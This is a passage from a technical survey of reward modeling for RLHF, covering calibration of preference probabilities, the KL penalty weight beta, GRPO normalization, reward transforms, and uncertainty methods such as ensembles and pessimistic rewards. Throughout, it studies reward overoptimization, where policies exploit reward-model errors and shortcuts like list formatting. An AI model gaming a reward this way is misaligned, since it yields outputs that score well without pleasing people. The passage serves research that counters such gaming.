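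For two responses, Z cancels. Training multiplies the odds of producing A rather than B by e^((r_A − r_B)/β). If the scores come from a Bradley-Terry model that reports a preference probability q, this factor is

(q/(1 − q))^(1/β).

The table compares an honest report of 0.7 with an overconfident report of 0.9 for a case where 70% of annotators prefer A. Its last two columns assume that the reference model produces A and B equally often.

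| β | Odds multiplied by, report 0.7 | Odds multiplied by, report 0.9 | Share of A, report 0.7 | Share of A, report 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 9 | 70% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 5.4 | 81 | 84% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 4,800 | 3.5 billion | 99.98% | over 99.99% |

If β = 1 and the reference model is equally likely to produce A and B, honest scores give a policy that produces A as often as people prefer it. Smaller values of β exaggerate even an honestly reported preference, along with any error in reporting it. At β = 0.1, the error makes little difference if the two responses start out equally likely, because the policy almost always produces A either way, but it matters if the reference model rarely produces A. If B starts out 10,000 times as likely as A, honest scores raise A to 32% of the two responses' combined probability, while overconfident scores raise it to nearly 100%.

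### Changing β to correct the scale

If a reward model overstates every score difference by the same factor, the developer can multiply β by that factor and get the same optimal policy as with honest scores. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that dividing all rewards by their standard deviation only rescales β. Developers tune β by trial and error, so they may correct a uniform error without noticing it.

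No single β can correct the reward model's error when that error varies between prompts. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer response A to response B on each of two prompts, but the reward model gives A a probability of 0.9 for a poem and 0.7 for a factual question. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of A over B by 81 for the poem and 5.4 for the question. Raising β to 1.3 lowers the poem's multiplier to 5.4, but it also lowers the question's to 1.9.

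The formula describes the optimum, which real training only approaches. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that PPO- and GRPO-style methods optimize approximations of the objective behind the formula. GRPO can depart from that optimum completely, because of the same division by the group's standard deviation that distorts the training of judges. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) derives the policy that GRPO training settles on. In groups of two, the division preserves only which response scored higher. If the prompt has just two possible responses, the size of the score difference cancels for any group size, so reported preference probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 lead to the same policy. For groups of two, a policy that starts out equally likely to produce either response, and β = 0.04, a common software default, the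 paper's equations imply that the trained policy produces the higher-scored response about 98% of the time.

Some errors of scale therefore don't affect GRPO with this division, but the division also discards honest information about how strong a preference is. Vojnovic and Yun show that the exponential formula applies again if developers leave out the division and use the ordinary KL penalty.

### Where order is enough

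In best-of-n selection, the policy writes n responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves the choice unchanged, even if the transformation differs from prompt to prompt. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model with a perfect ranking is always optimal for best-of-n selection. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) trains a policy to imitate the results of this selection, and its objective also depends only on the ranking.

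Other methods change the training goal so that only the order of the scores matters. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) replace each response's score with the share of the reference model's responses that score lower. They call this share a "calibrated reward", but it is a percentile, not an honest probability. A response that outscores nearly all the others gets a value near 1 whether 51% or 99% of people would prefer it to a typical one.

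Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, which means recovering the true reward up to a monotonic transformation, so the Bradley-Terry loss isn't necessary. An earlier version of their paper, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024), compares this to ordinary classification, where people use overconfident networks because they are accurate. It describes calibrated probabilities as a potentially harder target than a good ranking. As an alternative, the paper proposes a classifier that takes one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison, with the classifier's log-odds used as the reward. With a log loss, the classifier is trained to estimate the probability that a response beats a random opponent from the dataset, which doesn't determine the preference probability for a particular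 pair.

The argument holds for choosing among finished responses, where developers have good reason to use whatever loss ranks best. The paper names sampling-based optimization and contextual bandits as settings where order is enough. But its broader claim that a monotonic transformation "won't affect optimization results" is false for RLHF with a KL penalty. Preference probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9 for A over B rank the two responses the same way, but at β = 0.5 the trained policy's odds of producing A rather than B are about 15 times higher with 0.9 than with 0.7.

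The gaps between rewards can matter even without a penalty, because it isn't always certain which response will score best. Suppose a policy can either hedge or guess between two answers, with an even chance of being right. If a wrong guess scores 0, a hedge 2 and a right guess 3, hedging is better, because guessing averages only 1.5. If a hedge scores 1 instead, the order of the scores is the same, but guessing is now better.

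Three other common uses need scale:

- **Thresholds.** A developer who keeps only responses that beat a reference answer with probability 0.8 will admit many that people prefer 70% of the time if the model overstates those cases.
- **Comparisons between prompts.** To find the prompts where a new policy has improved most, a developer has to compare probabilities or score differences from different prompts, and an error that varies by prompt can reverse the result.
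- **Combined rewards.** Adding a helpfulness score to a harmlessness score sets an exchange rate between them. If one model doubles its score differences, its property gets twice the weight.

### An accurate reward that teaches slowly

Razin and colleagues relate how quickly a policy learns from a reward model to the *reward variance*, which measures how far apart the scores are for responses the current policy is likely to produce. If those responses get nearly the same score, the gradient of the objective is small. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the average variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the average variance to an eighth therefore doubles this lower bound.

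To test this, they used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, to stand in for people's true preferences. They trained five reward models on labels from it and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with each. They also built a version of the true reward that ranked responses in the same order but shrank the differences between their scores. All the rewards were on a common scale. The table compares four of the seven rewards.

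| Reward | Variance | Correctly ranked pairs of the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the policy's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Model trained on responses from an existing dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward with less separation | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the version with less separation raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate models did. That version ranks every pair exactly as the true reward does, so this is also direct evidence against relying on order alone. In the first couple of passes over the data, training on one of the trained models worked better than training on the true reward, but the advantage was temporary. With longer training on an imperfect model, the true reward levelled off sooner and could start to fall.

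Across the six reward models, excluding the true reward, the gain in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses, and 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy. Six models, including one built to be accurate and slow, can illustrate the theory but are not enough to estimate how reward models behave in general.

A policy can therefore learn slowly from an honest reward model. If annotators split 55 to 45 between two equally likely responses to a prompt, the honest score difference is 0.2 and the reward variance is 0.01. With a 90 to 10 split, the difference is 2.2 and the variance is about 120 times as large. An overconfident model would speed up learning on the first prompt, but only by exaggerating a weak preference. If the scores are close together on every prompt, a higher learning rate and a smaller β can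 compensate, but a single setting can't compensate separately for each prompt.

The best reward model for training also depends on the policy. Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models and found that different policies improved most with different ones. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score was also the one whose rewards had the highest variance for every policy. Policies trained with it made the largest gains in the reward they were trained on, but not in the true reward.

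### The log-sigmoid transformation

A developer with honest preference probabilities still has to decide how to turn them into a reward. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start from the policy they want. They call a response "good" if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response, and they want the policy to weight each response by

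π_ref(y) · P(good | y)^(1/β).

With β = 1, this is the distribution of the reference model's responses given that they are good. Comparing it with π* shows that the reward must be ln P(good | y). Under the Bradley-Terry model, that is

ln σ(r(y) − r_reference).

The reward is thus the logarithm of a preference probability, and it has the intended meaning only if that probability is honest.

The transformation limits how much a response gains from beating the reference response by a wider margin. If two responses beat the reference with probabilities 0.99 and 0.999, and β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the policy's odds of producing the second over the first by 10, while training on transformed scores multiplies them by only 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a reward model can reliably tell two such responses apart.

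It limits the harm from overconfidence in the same way, but mostly on one side. An example with β = 0.5 compares a response with one that ties with the reference.

| True probability → reported probability | Odds multiplied by, raw scores | Odds multiplied by, transformed scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 → 0.9 | 5.4 → 81 | 2.0 → 3.2 |
| 0.3 → 0.1 | 0.18 → 0.012 | 0.36 → 0.04 |

The transformation shrinks the error for the better response from a factor of 15 to a factor of 1.7. The error for the worse response is still a factor of 9, because the transformed reward is almost linear well below the reference.

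When several properties matter, Wang and colleagues add up the transformed rewards. If judgments of the properties are independent for a given response, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good in every respect. Suppose one response beats its references on helpfulness and harmlessness with probability 0.9 each, and another does so with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. Their raw scores have the same sum, so training on those scores wouldn't favor either response. Training on the transformed scores at β = 1 would multiply the odds of the first, more balanced response relative to the second by 1.8. If the harmlessness model doubled all its log-odds, training on the raw scores would favor the unbalanced response by a factor of 11, while training on the transformed scores would still favor the balanced one by a factor of 2.

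The choice of reference matters because Bradley-Terry training leaves a free constant for each prompt. The constant cancels in π* when the policy trains on raw scores, but not after a nonlinear transformation. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues set the reference score at an estimate of the 85th percentile of scores for the starting policy's responses to each prompt. For harmlessness, they used variations of "I can't answer that" as reference responses. In a helpfulness test, applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting a reference did worse than raw scores, and subtracting a reference without the log-sigmoid changed nothing.

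Policies trained with both steps beat the starting model more often than policies trained on raw scores did, at every distance from the starting model that Wang and colleagues tested. The policies trained with both steps also relied less on shortcuts such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to see a professional. But the evaluators were other language models, one of which was trained on the same preference data as the reward models. Wang and colleagues also didn't measure calibration, so the gains could come from capping the reward, whether or not the probabilities were honest.

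A later method in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) drops the logarithm and uses the preference probability itself as the reward, averaged over several reference responses. This reward has a lower limit as well as an upper one. With β = 0.5, no response can gain more than a factor of e² ≈ 7.4 in probability relative to another, however wrong the reward model is.

### Calibration as the policy changes

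Training changes the responses that the reward model has to score, so its calibration can change too. For a fixed prompt and reference response, the reward model stays calibrated if it was calibrated on the starting policy's responses and training reaches the exact optimum. By the formula for π*, this training multiplies the probability of every response with the same score by the same factor, so the mix of responses at each score stays the same.

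Policy training can amplify reward model errors on responses that were too rare to check. Suppose nearly all responses tie with the reference and the model correctly reports 0.5 for them. One response in 10,000 has an odd feature that leads the model to report 0.99, although people still split evenly. Before training, these responses add about 0.00005 to the ECE, which no test would detect. With β = 0.5 and raw scores, training multiplies their odds by 99² = 9,801. They then make up about half of the policy's output and the ECE rises to 0.24, while people like the policy no better than before. Uncertainty penalties are meant to limit how much training favors such responses.

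Calibration that holds only on average over prompts can also fail, because training shifts the policy more on some prompts than on others. A developer therefore has to measure calibration on the policy's own samples. Agnihotri and Kapoor did this for mathematics, testing the judge built by their company, FuturixAI. The judge's probabilities are about whether an answer is correct, not which answer people prefer.

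The researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy for 100 steps, changing only the reward between runs. Two of the rewards came from their judge and the ordinary next-token judge from their earlier comparisons. Both used a fixed Platt scaling, fitted on mathematics answers written by four other models. The researchers used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, so the rewards kept their scale. They measured calibration on the 25,600 answers the policy wrote in each run.

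| Reward | Accuracy on MATH500 | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | | |
| Random | 72.8% | | |
| Ordinary judge | 75.5% | 0.141 | 0.106 |
| Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge | 76.8% | 0.074 | 0.077 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | | |

Their judge was clearly better calibrated on the policy's samples than the ordinary judge, and it trained the policy about as well as the answer key did. It is unclear whether the better calibration helped. The 1.3-point lead over the ordinary judge has a 95% interval from −0.5 to 3.1 points and comes from one training run with each judge. Evaluating one saved policy twice gave results almost a point apart.

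Agnihotri and Kapoor note that in 57% of the groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, which left little for the policy to learn from a better judge. Another likely reason is that GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. Their judge's average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy, and the ordinary judge's stayed 9 to 13 points below. These gaps account for much of both judges' ECEs, but any part of the error shared by all the answers to a prompt cancels in the subtraction.

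Even a clear lead wouldn't have isolated the effect of calibration, because their judge also ranked answers better. When only one answer in a group was right, it ranked that answer first 59% of the time, against 52% for the ordinary judge. A cleaner experiment would train two policies with the same judge but, in one run, distort its probabilities with an increasing function that preserves the ranking.

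In another run, Agnihotri and Kapoor trained the policy for 50 steps on 1,758 problems it mostly failed. The judge became overconfident on these problems. As mentioned earlier, its average was 0.28, while only 17% of answers were correct. The policy reached 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% when trained on the answer key, a difference again within the noise. They attribute the shortfall to the judge's overconfidence. Right answers earned an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, a much smaller gap than the answer key's 1 and 0. But the reward also gave partial credit for correct steps, so a typical wrong answer would have earned about 0.25 even if the judge had been certain it was wrong. The judge was also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones on these problems, which overconfidence alone doesn't explain.

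### The policy's own confidence

Training on a calibrated reward doesn't make the policy's answer frequencies calibrated. Suppose one answer is correct with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4, and the reward for each equals that probability. If the policy initially gives both answers equally often, the optimal policy gives the first answer 88% of the time with β = 0.1 and practically always with β = 0.01. If these frequencies are read as the policy's confidence, they are badly overconfident, because the first answer has only a 60% chance of being correct.

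*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) traces the overconfidence of models trained on checkable answers to the same pressure, since maximizing expected accuracy favors policies that concentrate probability on one answer. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) proposes a training signal based on AUC, which measures how often a correct answer gets more confidence than a wrong one. AUC depends only on how confidence ranks the answers, so a model can have a high AUC even if the answers it gives with 0.8 confidence aren't correct 80% of the time.

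Reward models can also affect the confidence that a policy states in words. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, appended random confidence scores to responses from RewardBench. Reward models consistently rated the same response higher with a confidence score of 7 to 10 than with one of 0 to 3, even when the response was bad. Preference datasets rarely contain such scores, so the training loss hardly determines how a reward model treats them. Policies trained with RLHF stated high confidence more often than the models they started from.

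Leng and colleagues tried two remedies. The first fine-tunes the reward model to prefer high stated confidence on chosen responses and low stated confidence on rejected ones. On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, this lowered an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy's ECE by 6.4 points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points. The method improves the calibration of the policy's stated confidence, not of the reward model's preference probabilities, although they call the result a calibrated reward model.

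The second remedy leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward to

r + 2(r − average)(s − 0.5),

where r is the score of the response without its confidence statement, "average" is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. This lowered the ECE too. But for a given response the reward is linear in s, so the policy does best by stating 1 whenever it expects an above-average score and 0 whenever it expects a below-average one. That is the incentive of the linear score again, and longer training could push the stated confidence to those extremes.

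## How uncertainty estimates are used to restrain optimization

A reward model may output a preference probability of 0.5 because there is good evidence that people split evenly, or because there is too little evidence to predict which response they prefer. The distinction matters once a policy trains on the scores. If people do split evenly, the policy can produce either response without much harm. If the evidence is lacking, one response may be far worse than its score suggests, and training tends to favor such responses. Developers therefore estimate the uncertainty of each reward and lower the rewards that look unreliable. This often helps, but it can't correct errors that the uncertainty estimate doesn't reflect.

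### Two meanings of the same report

Disagreement among annotators is a form of *aleatoric uncertainty*, randomness that would remain even for someone who knew p exactly. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance about p itself. *RewardUQ* gives the standard way to separate them. If a model considers several values of p plausible, then

variance of one vote = variance of p + average of p(1 − p).

The first term on the right is epistemic and the second is aleatoric.

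| Plausible values of p | Report | Epistemic part | Aleatoric part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 or 0.9, equally likely | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

In both rows a single vote goes to A half the time, so any loss computed on single votes has the same expected value for the two states of knowledge. Two votes on the same pair would reveal the difference, since they agree 50% of the time in the first row and 82% in the second. Most preference datasets have only one vote per pair, so developers usually look instead at how much a score depends on randomness in training, or at how well the training data cover a response.

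### Reward overoptimization

Researchers usually want these estimates to limit *reward overoptimization*. As a policy trains, its reward model score keeps rising, while its true quality rises at first and then often falls.

Measuring this with people would be expensive, so researchers often use a method that Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton introduced in 2023. A large "gold" reward model labels the comparisons in place of human annotators. Researchers train smaller proxy reward models on those labels, train the policy against a proxy, and use the gold model to check whether the policy has really improved.

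### Ensembles

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, train five reward models on the same data, starting from the same pretrained network. Only the random seed differs, which changes the initial weights of the final layer and the order of the data. They then combine the five scores in one of three ways:

- The mean rule takes the average.
- The worst-case rule takes the lowest score.
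- The variance rule takes the average minus λ times the variance of the scores.

In the earlier example, a response with an odd feature starts at one in 10,000, and the reward model wrongly gives it a 0.99 probability of being preferred to the reference response. Suppose four of five ensemble members make this mistake, the fifth correctly gives 0.5, and β = 0.5. Scores are relative to the reference.

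| Rule | Reward | Odds multiplied by | Final share of the policy's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fooled model | 4.60 | 9,801 | 49.5% |
| Mean | 3.68 | 1,560 | 13.5% |
| Variance, λ = 1 | 0.30 | 1.8 | 0.02% |
| Worst case | 0 | 1 | 0.01% |

The mean helps, but it still follows the majority. One dissenting member is enough for the other two rules.

These rules need scores with a common zero point, which the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't provide. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that each member can add its own constant to all the scores for a prompt, which makes the minimum and the median meaningless. These constants also distort the variance. Suppose one member scores responses A and B at 1 and 0, and another scores them at 0 and 1. Both responses have a variance of 0.25. Adding 10 to the second member's scores changes none of its preference probabilities,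 but it raises the variance to 20.25 for A and 30.25 for B, so the variance rule now heavily favors A. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero. *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty and describes it as a crucial step that people often overlook.

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) objects to the memory and computation that an ensemble takes, even when its members are small adapters on a shared network. Training several small output heads on one frozen network takes less of both. In the version that *RewardUQ* tests, a penalty keeps each head near its random starting weights. The heads' scores move closer together where the data determine the score, but stay widely spread elsewhere because the heads keep their initial differences.

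### A Bayesian final layer

Another method needs only one model. The score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's internal state z, and a Bayesian treatment gives the weights a probability distribution instead of fixed values. The distribution starts as a normal one centered on zero. After training, a normal approximation centers it on the best-fitting weights, with a spread that depends on the matrix

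H = a·I + Σ (z_chosen − z_rejected)(z_chosen − z_rejected)ᵀ,

where a sets the strength of the starting assumption, I is the identity matrix and the sum runs over the training pairs. The standard deviation of a response's score is then √(zᵀH⁻¹z).

For example, with a single feature and a = 1, if 99 training pairs differ by one unit of the feature, H is 100 and a response with one unit of the feature has a standard deviation of 0.1. If no training pair differs in that feature, the standard deviation is 1.

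Swapping the chosen and rejected responses leaves each term in this formula unchanged, so ninety-nine comparisons reduce the uncertainty equally whether annotators agreed on all of them or split almost evenly. (The full approximation also weights each pair by q(1 − q), where q is the predicted probability. *RewardUQ* drops the weights to save computation.) The estimate therefore measures coverage rather than disagreement, which is what a developer wants here. But it measures coverage only in terms of the features the network already has, so the standard deviation will be small for a bad response that the network represents almost exactly as it represents good ones.

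*RewardUQ* bounds the preference probability for a pair of responses by comparing the top of one response's score interval with the bottom of the other's. If both responses contain the same unfamiliar feature, its contribution cancels in the score difference, but the bounds count it twice. Putting z_A − z_B into the formula would avoid this.

### Models that predict a mean and a variance

*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (PURM; Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adds a second output to the reward model, so that it predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each response. The probability that response A beats response B is the average of σ(z), where z is normally distributed with mean equal to A's mean minus B's and variance equal to the sum of their variances.

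The log loss on this probability is strictly proper for p, but it only loosely determines the variance. A mean difference of 0.85 with no variance gives a probability of 0.70, and so does a mean difference of 1.80 with a standard deviation of 3, so the loss on that pair is the same for both. Patterns across many pairs can distinguish them, but disagreement among annotators also produces such patterns, and Siththaranjan and colleagues used a similar model to detect that disagreement. *RewardUQ* classes this kind of variance as aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty about the rewards should vanish with unlimited data, but variance that reflects disagreement should remain.

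The code in the paper's appendix also differs from its formula. The code averages the log loss over random draws of z, while the formula takes the log loss of the average probability. Because the log loss is convex in z, any variance in z raises the average loss, so the code's loss is lowest when every response has zero variance. If the experiments used that code, the learned variances reflect how far training had shrunk them by the time it stopped.

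Sun and colleagues measure how much a response's score distribution overlaps with those of up to 10,000 earlier responses, and subtract a multiple of the average overlap from the reward, rather than penalizing the variance itself. The table applies their formula to a case in which every other response's score distribution has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Mean score of the response | Overlap, standard deviation 1 | Overlap, standard deviation 4 |
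|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.40 |

With this measure, greater uncertainty increases the penalty for a response with an unusually high score, as intended, but reduces it for an average response. A response that the model scores at 6 with misplaced confidence gets almost no penalty, although this is the kind of response that causes overoptimization.

In tests, the overlap rose as the researchers flipped more of the training labels, peaked when about half were flipped, and then fell. It was also 48% to 110% higher on unfamiliar material, such as legal questions and Japanese text, than on ordinary chat. Sun and colleagues present this as success at detecting both kinds of uncertainty. It is a drawback for restraining a policy, because the developer can't tell from the overlap which kind is present.

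### How the estimators compare

*RewardUQ* (February 2026) compares its four methods using the ranking score mentioned earlier, which counts a prediction as confident when the score intervals of the two responses don't overlap.

The Bayesian layer did best in most settings but fell behind an ensemble of small heads when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The Bayesian layer and the small heads, which leave the network frozen, did much better when they started from a model tuned for reward modeling on about 26 million preference pairs. Methods that adjust the network itself did better than they did when the starting point was an ordinary language model. Most earlier studies started from ordinary language models, so they may have underrated the two frozen-network methods, which take less compute.

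When the network is frozen, though, the spread across heads measures only uncertainty in the last layer, and every head shares any mistake the network learned from those 26 million pairs.

The check on the intervals also counts only observed frequencies outside the predicted bounds, so bounds of 0 and 1 would pass perfectly. The ranking score offsets this leniency by giving no credit for overlapping intervals. *RewardUQ* deliberately trained no policies, so it can't show whether better intervals lead to better policies.

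### A pessimistic reward

Hahami and colleagues derive the three ensemble rules from one formula. They treat the reward of a response as a random quantity r with distribution P, such as the scores of an ensemble. An imaginary adversary may replace P with any distribution Q in order to lower the average reward, but pays b times the KL divergence of Q from P. The adversary minimizes

E_Q[r] + b · KL(Q, P).

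Let Q* be the distribution P after weighting each value by e^(−r/b) and rescaling. The total then equals

−b ln E_P[e^(−r/b)] + b · KL(Q, Q*).

The adversary controls only the second term, which is zero when Q = Q*. The cautious reward is therefore −b ln E[e^(−r/b)]. This derivation is the same as the one for the optimal policy under a KL penalty, with the sign of the reward reversed.

As b grows, the adversary stays closer to P, and the formula approaches the mean. As b approaches zero, the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score, and the formula gives the worst case. If P is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance v, the result is exactly μ − v/(2b), which is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2b). For other distributions, the variance rule keeps only the first two terms of the formula's infinite series expansion.

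If eight reward models in an ensemble of ten score a response at 2 and the other two score it at −2, the mean score is 1.2 and the variance is 2.56.

| b | Adversary's weight on the two low scores | Exact formula | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27% | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 93% | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.25 | over 99.99% | −1.60 | −3.92 |

At b = 1 the variance rule is too lenient. At b = 0.25 it gives a reward far below any member's, which no reweighting of the ten scores could produce. The variance here is the sum of squared deviations divided by ten. Hahami and colleagues divide by nine, which gives rewards of −0.22 at b = 1 and −4.49 at b = 0.25.

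They still recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles, because the finer shape of a distribution is hard to estimate from a handful of scores. With five members, even the variance has a typical relative error of 71%. That reasoning is fair when the scores form a single cluster, but when they form two, as here, the exact formula seems safer because its result can never fall below the lowest score.

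A policy trained on one member alone would multiply a response's probability by a factor of e^(r/β), before rescaling, where β is the policy's own penalty weight. If b = β, the exact formula uses the harmonic mean of the members' factors, and the mean rule uses their geometric mean. In the example with β = 1, these means are 0.63 and 3.3.

Hahami and colleagues derive an optimistic version, +β ln E[e^(r/β)], by treating policy training as Bayesian inference and averaging over the uncertain reward. This version uses the arithmetic mean of the factors, 5.9 in the example, which raises the effective reward to 1.78, above the average score. Probability theory alone therefore doesn't require pessimism, but the developer adds it because optimization tends to favor responses whose rewards are overestimated.

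Hahami and colleagues set b equal to β for simplicity, though they note that the two play different roles. This gives developers one less setting to tune, but it can make the penalties very large. Coste and colleagues got their best results in best-of-n selection with λ = 0.5, and in policy training they used KL weights as low as 0.01. Setting b equal to a weight of 0.01 would make λ = 50, so a standard deviation of 0.3 would lower a response's score by 4.5 points. The derivation comes without experiments, so nobody has yet shown that setting b equal to β works well.

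### When the variance is wrong

A variance penalty affects the policy only if the variance differs between responses to the same prompt, because an equal penalty on all of them cancels out. Suppose responses A and B both have a mean score of 2, with a typical error (standard deviation) of 1 point for A and 0.5 points for B. With b = 1, the penalty is half the variance, so the correct penalties are 0.5 for A and 0.125 for B, and the policy should lean towards B. If the ensemble's standard deviation for A is only 0.3, A's penalty falls to 0.045, below B's 0.125, and the policy leans towards A, the riskier response.

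Overstating every standard deviation by a factor of two makes every penalty four times too large. A developer can unknowingly offset this by tuning λ, just as tuning β can offset a uniform error in the scores. If λ is fixed at 1/(2β), the error directly affects the policy. Hahami and colleagues suggest that tuning λ freely may have hidden miscalibration in earlier work.

An accurate variance estimate can also include disagreement among annotators, which doesn't make the reward unreliable. Penalizing this variance steers the policy away from poems, jokes and political topics, even where the reward model has enough data to predict accurately how people split. Some developers may want a policy that avoids divisive answers, but that is a decision about whose preferences count, which is separate from whether the rewards are reliable.

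### Tests of pessimism

Coste and colleagues trained proxy reward models with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters on labels from a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. With a 44-million-parameter proxy, choosing the best of up to 12,500 responses by ensemble score raised the final gold score by about 30% over a single reward model, and by about 75% with flipped labels. The worst-case and variance rules showed no overoptimization, but the mean rule did when some labels were flipped.

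Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Pessimism reduced it but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty of weight 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to eliminate it, which clearly lowered quality. However, Coste and colleagues trained each reward model for five passes over the data, and Zhu and colleagues saw overfitting after one or two. The ensembles may therefore have partly been correcting for overfitting that shorter training would have avoided.

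Later methods change where the uncertainty enters. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, leave the reward alone and multiply each response's KL penalty by the variance of its reward. They give the optimal policy as

π_ref(y) · e^(R(y)/(βσ²(y))), rescaled to add up to 1,

where R is the estimated reward and σ² its variance. That formula omits a constant. Setting the derivative of their objective to zero gives an exponent of (R − c)/(βσ²) − 1, where c makes the probabilities add up to 1. Without c, the result would depend on where the reward scale has its zero, which is arbitrary for Bradley-Terry scores. Either way, a high variance weakens the reward's effect in both directions, so a response with an uncertain low score loses less probability than one with a certain low score.

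The variance-aware method and ordinary PPO were each used to train 80 policies for every combination of language model and reward source. For GPT-2 with an ensemble of ten reward models, the average true reward was about the same (0.34 for the variance-aware method and 0.31 for ordinary PPO), but only 5% of the variance-aware policies did worse than the starting model, compared with 29% of the ordinary PPO policies. This lower risk would be valuable to a developer who can train only one policy.

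The other six combinations are less relevant to epistemic uncertainty. In these, a language model simulated a diverse population and gave a range of scores, wider where people would disagree. The experimenters drew each reward at random from the range and defined the midpoint as the true reward. In the algorithm as printed, a range 20 points wide also makes the KL penalty 33 times as strong as in ordinary PPO. Comparing the method with ordinary PPO under a stronger constant penalty would show how much of the stability comes from the variance estimates.

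Pessimism in best-of-n selection has had smaller effects. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) selects the response with the highest lower confidence bound, using a linear layer on a frozen language model. The lower bound beat the plain score in 17 of 20 comparisons, usually by 1 or 2%, but it didn't stop overoptimization. As the number of candidates rose from 40 to 128, the gold score fell from 295 to 244 with ordinary selection and from 300 to 250 with pessimistic selection.

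Sun and colleagues report a larger benefit for PURM in reinforcement learning. They scored the policies with a second reward model, trained on the other half of the preference data. With an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, the policies' scores began to fall after about 1,500 steps, and an ensemble of five delayed this slightly. With PURM, scores reached a higher peak and began to fall at about 3,000 steps. The penalty needed tuning. Without it, PURM had only a slight advantage over the ordinary model, and with a penalty ten times as large, the policy failed to learn a stable strategy. The scoring model was trained on the same kind of data as the reward models being tested, so its scores may not reflect some of their mistakes.

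The newest of these methods uses no separate reward model. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) splits the preference data into equal parts and trains one DPO policy on each. For each response, it takes the lowest probability any policy gives it, after correcting for per-prompt constants, and rescales the results to form a combined policy. This applies the worst-case rule to implicit rewards. Sampling from the combined policy doesn't require computing it for every response. The method draws a response from one of the trained policies and uses the others' probabilities to determine how often to accept it. A faster approximation combines the policies token by token.

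In their tests, ordinary DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few passes over the data and then fell sharply, while the combined policy's rose and stayed level. Two or three members were enough, and adding more hurt two of the models because each member then had less data. Coste and colleagues had avoided splitting their data for the same reason. Comparing the methods by passes over the data somewhat favors the combined policy, because with three members each policy makes only a third as many updates per pass as ordinary DPO. But the combined policy also had a higher win rate than two other cautious versions of DPO at their best points, 76% against 71% and 70% for a Llama model.

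### Errors that every member shares

An ensemble's spread reflects only the errors on which its members differ. Suppose each member's error has a shared part with variance 1 and an independent part with variance 0.25. As the developer adds members, the measured variance settles at 0.25. Averaging removes the independent part but not the shared part. If all five members assign 0.99 to the response with the odd feature, the variance is zero, and that response ends up as about half of the policy's output under every rule.

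Eisenstein and colleagues investigated where shared errors come from. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each five times on preference data, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. The 25 had similar accuracy on ordinary test pairs. On summaries, for instance, the 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They disagreed more under optimization. When two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more, including on high scores for responses that models from other runs scored lower.

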